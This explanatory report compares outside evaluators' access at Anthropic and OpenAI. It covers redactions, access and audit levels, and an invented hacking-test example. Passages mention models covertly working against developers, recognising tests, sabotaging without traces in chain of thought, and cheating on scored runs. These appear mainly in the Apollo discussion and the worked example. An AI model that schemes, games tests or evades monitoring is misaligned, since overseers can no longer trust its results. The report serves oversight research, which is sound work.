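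Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

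Anthropic gives its other evaluators weaker rights. It has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that Anthropic also calls an independent evaluator, is in that tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report, and Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards.

OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. The table compares the terms for two of them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

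| Evaluator | People and time | What they can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can | Its findings, with redactions it can publicly dispute |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, saved copies from different points in training, training data and flagged behaviour | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
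| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts | Findings on released models only, with redactions |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will have access to the run's transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, analyses what happens inside models. Its findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an outside check.

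These terms give outsiders much more time than the six days of the August investigation but still fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but judges that the company has not kept its word.

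Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction may matter most for future incidents. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on such a model, and outsiders would not learn of a similar problem from Transluce's public report, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

Transluce has secured a term that researchers on the trial platforms lack. It can ask OpenAI for more access at any time. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Similarly, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something employees told Apollo. Apollo can publish the information itself only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

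Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The main flaw is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. There is also no settled system for funding independent evaluators, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies for these assessments. In the same announcement, Anthropic says that it and Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to put at least $1 billion into evaluation over five years.

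### What Anthropic redacted, and why

An assessment that METR published on 5 November shows what such access can add and how little of it may reach readers. METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff to study how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

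METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. This comparison is the nearest AI equivalent of checking a journal article against the study report behind it, and the public document was again the more reassuring one.

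But readers cannot repeat the comparison. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that details of what drives the speedup might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

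Drug companies had no real equivalent of this last argument. A rival that copied the design of a Tamiflu trial would not have made influenza more dangerous. If faster AI development is itself a risk, publishing a recipe for it does harm even when the recipe is also evidence. The trouble is that the same redaction protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider has no way to tell which reason carried more weight. (The assessment began before Anthropic's September pledge and is separate from the embedded programme, so the new team may fare better.)

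The EMA's experience suggests that someone other than the AI developer should decide what is redacted from AI logs. The agency makes companies justify each commercial redaction and has accepted very few. AI developers might be able to justify more, but nobody can know while they judge their own requests. METR improved on the EMA in one respect by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, whereas the EMA does not tell readers why it accepted a redaction.

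People who favour outside scrutiny disagree about whether this is good enough. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details of AI systems are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so the public should rely on auditors who see everything and publish their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI in August, doubts that the field is ready to rely on auditors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control.

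METR's assessment supports Cotra on this point. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about it. A financial auditor can check a cash balance against a bank statement, but METR had to weigh ambiguous evidence, and two competent teams might well have weighed it differently. Teams disagreed about Tamiflu too, but readers could at least trace much of that disagreement to the choice of patients. Confidential auditing is therefore most convincing for narrow factual claims, such as whether a developer ran a test and how many runs passed.

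### How AI logs differ from patient records

Patient privacy was the best reason to restrict trial data, but it hardly applies to many AI tests. A hacking benchmark tests a program, and the people in its tasks are usually invented. Privacy does matter when evaluators study how a model behaves in real use, because those logs contain what customers and employees typed. Changing a date or an age band does little to disguise someone who has pasted in a whole email. Anthropic's decision to withhold customer data even from METR is easier to defend than its secrecy about architecture, but it means METR may miss misbehaviour that appears only with customers.

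Chains of thought can reveal how a developer trained its model, so the part of a log that most helps a safety researcher may also be the part that most helps a competitor. By contrast, the commercial secrets in a clinical study report tend to concern manufacturing or laboratory methods, which a regulator can black out without removing the table of side effects.

Some logs are also dangerous to release. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed transcripts could reveal information about particular pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and suggest redacting whatever is not essential to the result. In a biology test, however, the dangerous passage is often essential to the result. A drug company can remove the date of a patient's hospital stay and still show that the patient was in hospital. But if an AI company removes the steps a model proposed for growing a virus, readers cannot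 judge whether they would have worked. Such transcripts need to be read unredacted by people cleared to see them.

Publication can also spoil a test if developers train later models on the questions, a problem that finished drug trials don't have. The EMA lets companies redact the interim results of blinded trials only temporarily. Evaluators could similarly withhold the transcripts for a set of tasks until they stop using those tasks, then publish them.

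The slower trial routes would be less useful for AI logs because developers replace models within months. A reanalysis of paroxetine was still worth publishing 14 years after the original article because doctors were still prescribing the drug. A researcher who waited 17 months for logs, as one team did for trial data through YODA, would probably be studying a model that few people still used. Even METR's review of Anthropic's models as of 15 July appeared 16 weeks later. Old logs would still help researchers learn how tests go wrong, but to inform a release decision, researchers need access before it is made.

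AI researchers have a large advantage over trial researchers because they can rerun a test, whereas nobody can repeat the eight weeks of Study 329 with the same 275 adolescents. Outsiders who have the tasks, the settings and the model can check a score without the developer's logs. In the made-up example of 200 runs, the corrected score was 14 per cent. A second set of 200 runs that scored 10 per cent would not contradict it, because a difference of that size easily arises by chance, but a score of 30 per cent would contradict it.

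Rerunning also requires the same version of the model, and Charnock and colleagues stress that outsiders need continued access to a version after the developer replaces it. Nor can rerunning recreate a past event. The investigators at OpenAI could not use the main model from the July attack, and even with it they could not have expected 1,200 agents to repeat their actions. Outsiders therefore need the original logs most for incidents and for tests of models they cannot run themselves.

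### How much access is enough

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that developers, evaluators and officials can describe the access they have agreed on. Each level specifies what an evaluator can do with the model and what the developer reveals about it. The paper also links each level to one of the standards the Code of Practice uses to define "appropriate" access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
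|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | A small update, or a model with low risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal values, or train the model further on chosen data | Substantial | A model with much greater abilities | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: inspect and change the internal workings | Comprehensive | A leap in abilities, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

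An evaluator with black-box access has to ask a model the same question many times and count the results to estimate how likely it is to give a certain answer. With grey-box access, she can read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, so she needs fewer runs for an equally precise estimate. Further training can bring out an ability that the model does not show when prompted. With white-box access, she can look in the model's internal activity for signs of deception that might never appear in its text. Each increase in access also makes the model's design easier to steal, though she can work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers.

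Logs fall under more than one of the three access levels. The raw chain of thought from an evaluator's own tests counts as black-box access, the lowest level, while full transcripts of the developer's internal tests count as comprehensive information, the highest. Transluce will read many such transcripts at OpenAI, but its terms do not mention inspecting the models' inner workings. Charnock and colleagues present their scheme as a set of options and warn that more of one kind of access cannot simply replace another. A contract should therefore specify which logs it covers instead of only naming an access level.

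Brundage and colleagues instead use levels to describe how confident readers can be in an audit. At AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public material, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know this work well but would also gain from more demand for it.

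By this scale, the Cochrane reviewers were well below AAL-2 when they mistook the first chapters of Roche's reports for the complete reports. The outsiders at OpenAI did better because they could check the transcripts against the message board. Even if an auditor reads many transcripts, it is relying on the developer's word unless it can check that the developer has handed over all its runs.

Apollo argues for deeper access because it looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and good behaviour in tests proves little if a model can recognise a test. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or refute them and report publicly. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies this approach at OpenAI. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether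 strong tests provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim supports the two before it. If a model can plan sabotage without leaving traces in its chain of thought, finding nothing in the logs is weak evidence that nothing happened. Evaluators can examine the first claim properly only if they see the training data and rewards, so Apollo wants more than transcripts. Fixing the claims beforehand also partly serves the purpose of a statistical analysis plan, because the developer cannot later replace a failed claim with one that succeeded. The developer can still, as Cotra worries, make its claims too vague to fail.

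### An illustration: three tiers for one hacking test

In this invented example, a developer has an unreleased model attempt 60 hacking tasks ten times each, with the model's safeguards switched off. The developer has promised stronger security if the model succeeds in at least 20 per cent of runs. The scorer marks 108 of the 600 runs, or 18 per cent, as successful, so the developer announces that the model is below the threshold.

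| | Public | Vetted researchers | Auditor or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Score, margin of error, and counts of refusals, crashes and suspected cheating | The same, with the outcome of every run | The same, with earlier and abandoned runs |
| Method | The plan fixed before the test, the settings and how the scorer works | The scorer's code and the prompts | Everything, including how the developer chose the tasks |
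| Transcripts | All runs on five harmless tasks; the rest when the developer retires the tasks | All 600, with chains of thought but without working attack code | All 600, unredacted |
| The model | None before release | None, or limited reruns | Reruns on a preserved copy |
| Where | Open website | Secure workspace, under a data use agreement | The developer's premises |
| Who can refuse | Nobody | An intermediary, not the developer | Nobody, if the law provides for it |

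The public file should include a numbered list of all 600 runs, even though most transcripts stay closed, for the same reason that IQWiG asked Pfizer for a complete list of trials.

The vetted researchers read the transcripts with an AI tool and check its results by hand. They find that 6 of the 108 successes came from cheating, and that the model had refused to continue in 120 of the failed runs. Counting the cheating runs as failures lowers the score to 102 of 600, or 17 per cent. Also leaving out the refusals raises it to 102 of 480, just over 21 per cent, which is above the threshold. The researchers cannot prove that the model would have done as well on the runs it refused. But a criminal might find a way round the refusals, so the developer's 18 per cent is no longer reassuring.

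They can reach this result without seeing any attack code. The developer replaces the code it removes with labels such as "working attack on the login page", much as companies keep the term "urinary retention" when they conceal a patient's identity. These labels could be misleading, so the auditor compares a random sample with the original code. The auditor also checks the list of runs against the developer's computing records. Suppose it finds 50 earlier runs in which the model had better tools and succeeded more often. The vetted researchers could not have discovered these runs, because the developer never listed them.

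The auditor would need access before release, for at least the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate. Researchers could start on release day if the intermediary had approved them in advance. The intermediary should accept "checking the published result" as a sufficient purpose, so that nobody can reject a reanalysis for lack of scientific merit, as Pfizer did.

Reading the logs would be affordable. The August investigators used roughly $300 of computing per transcript. At that rate, 600 transcripts would cost $180,000, and shorter ones would probably cost much less. Getting developers to share the logs would be harder. They could adopt the public tier now, but the vetted tier would need an intermediary that they trust with chains of thought. In the auditor's tier, a developer could still refuse unless a law, a court or a large customer made refusal expensive.
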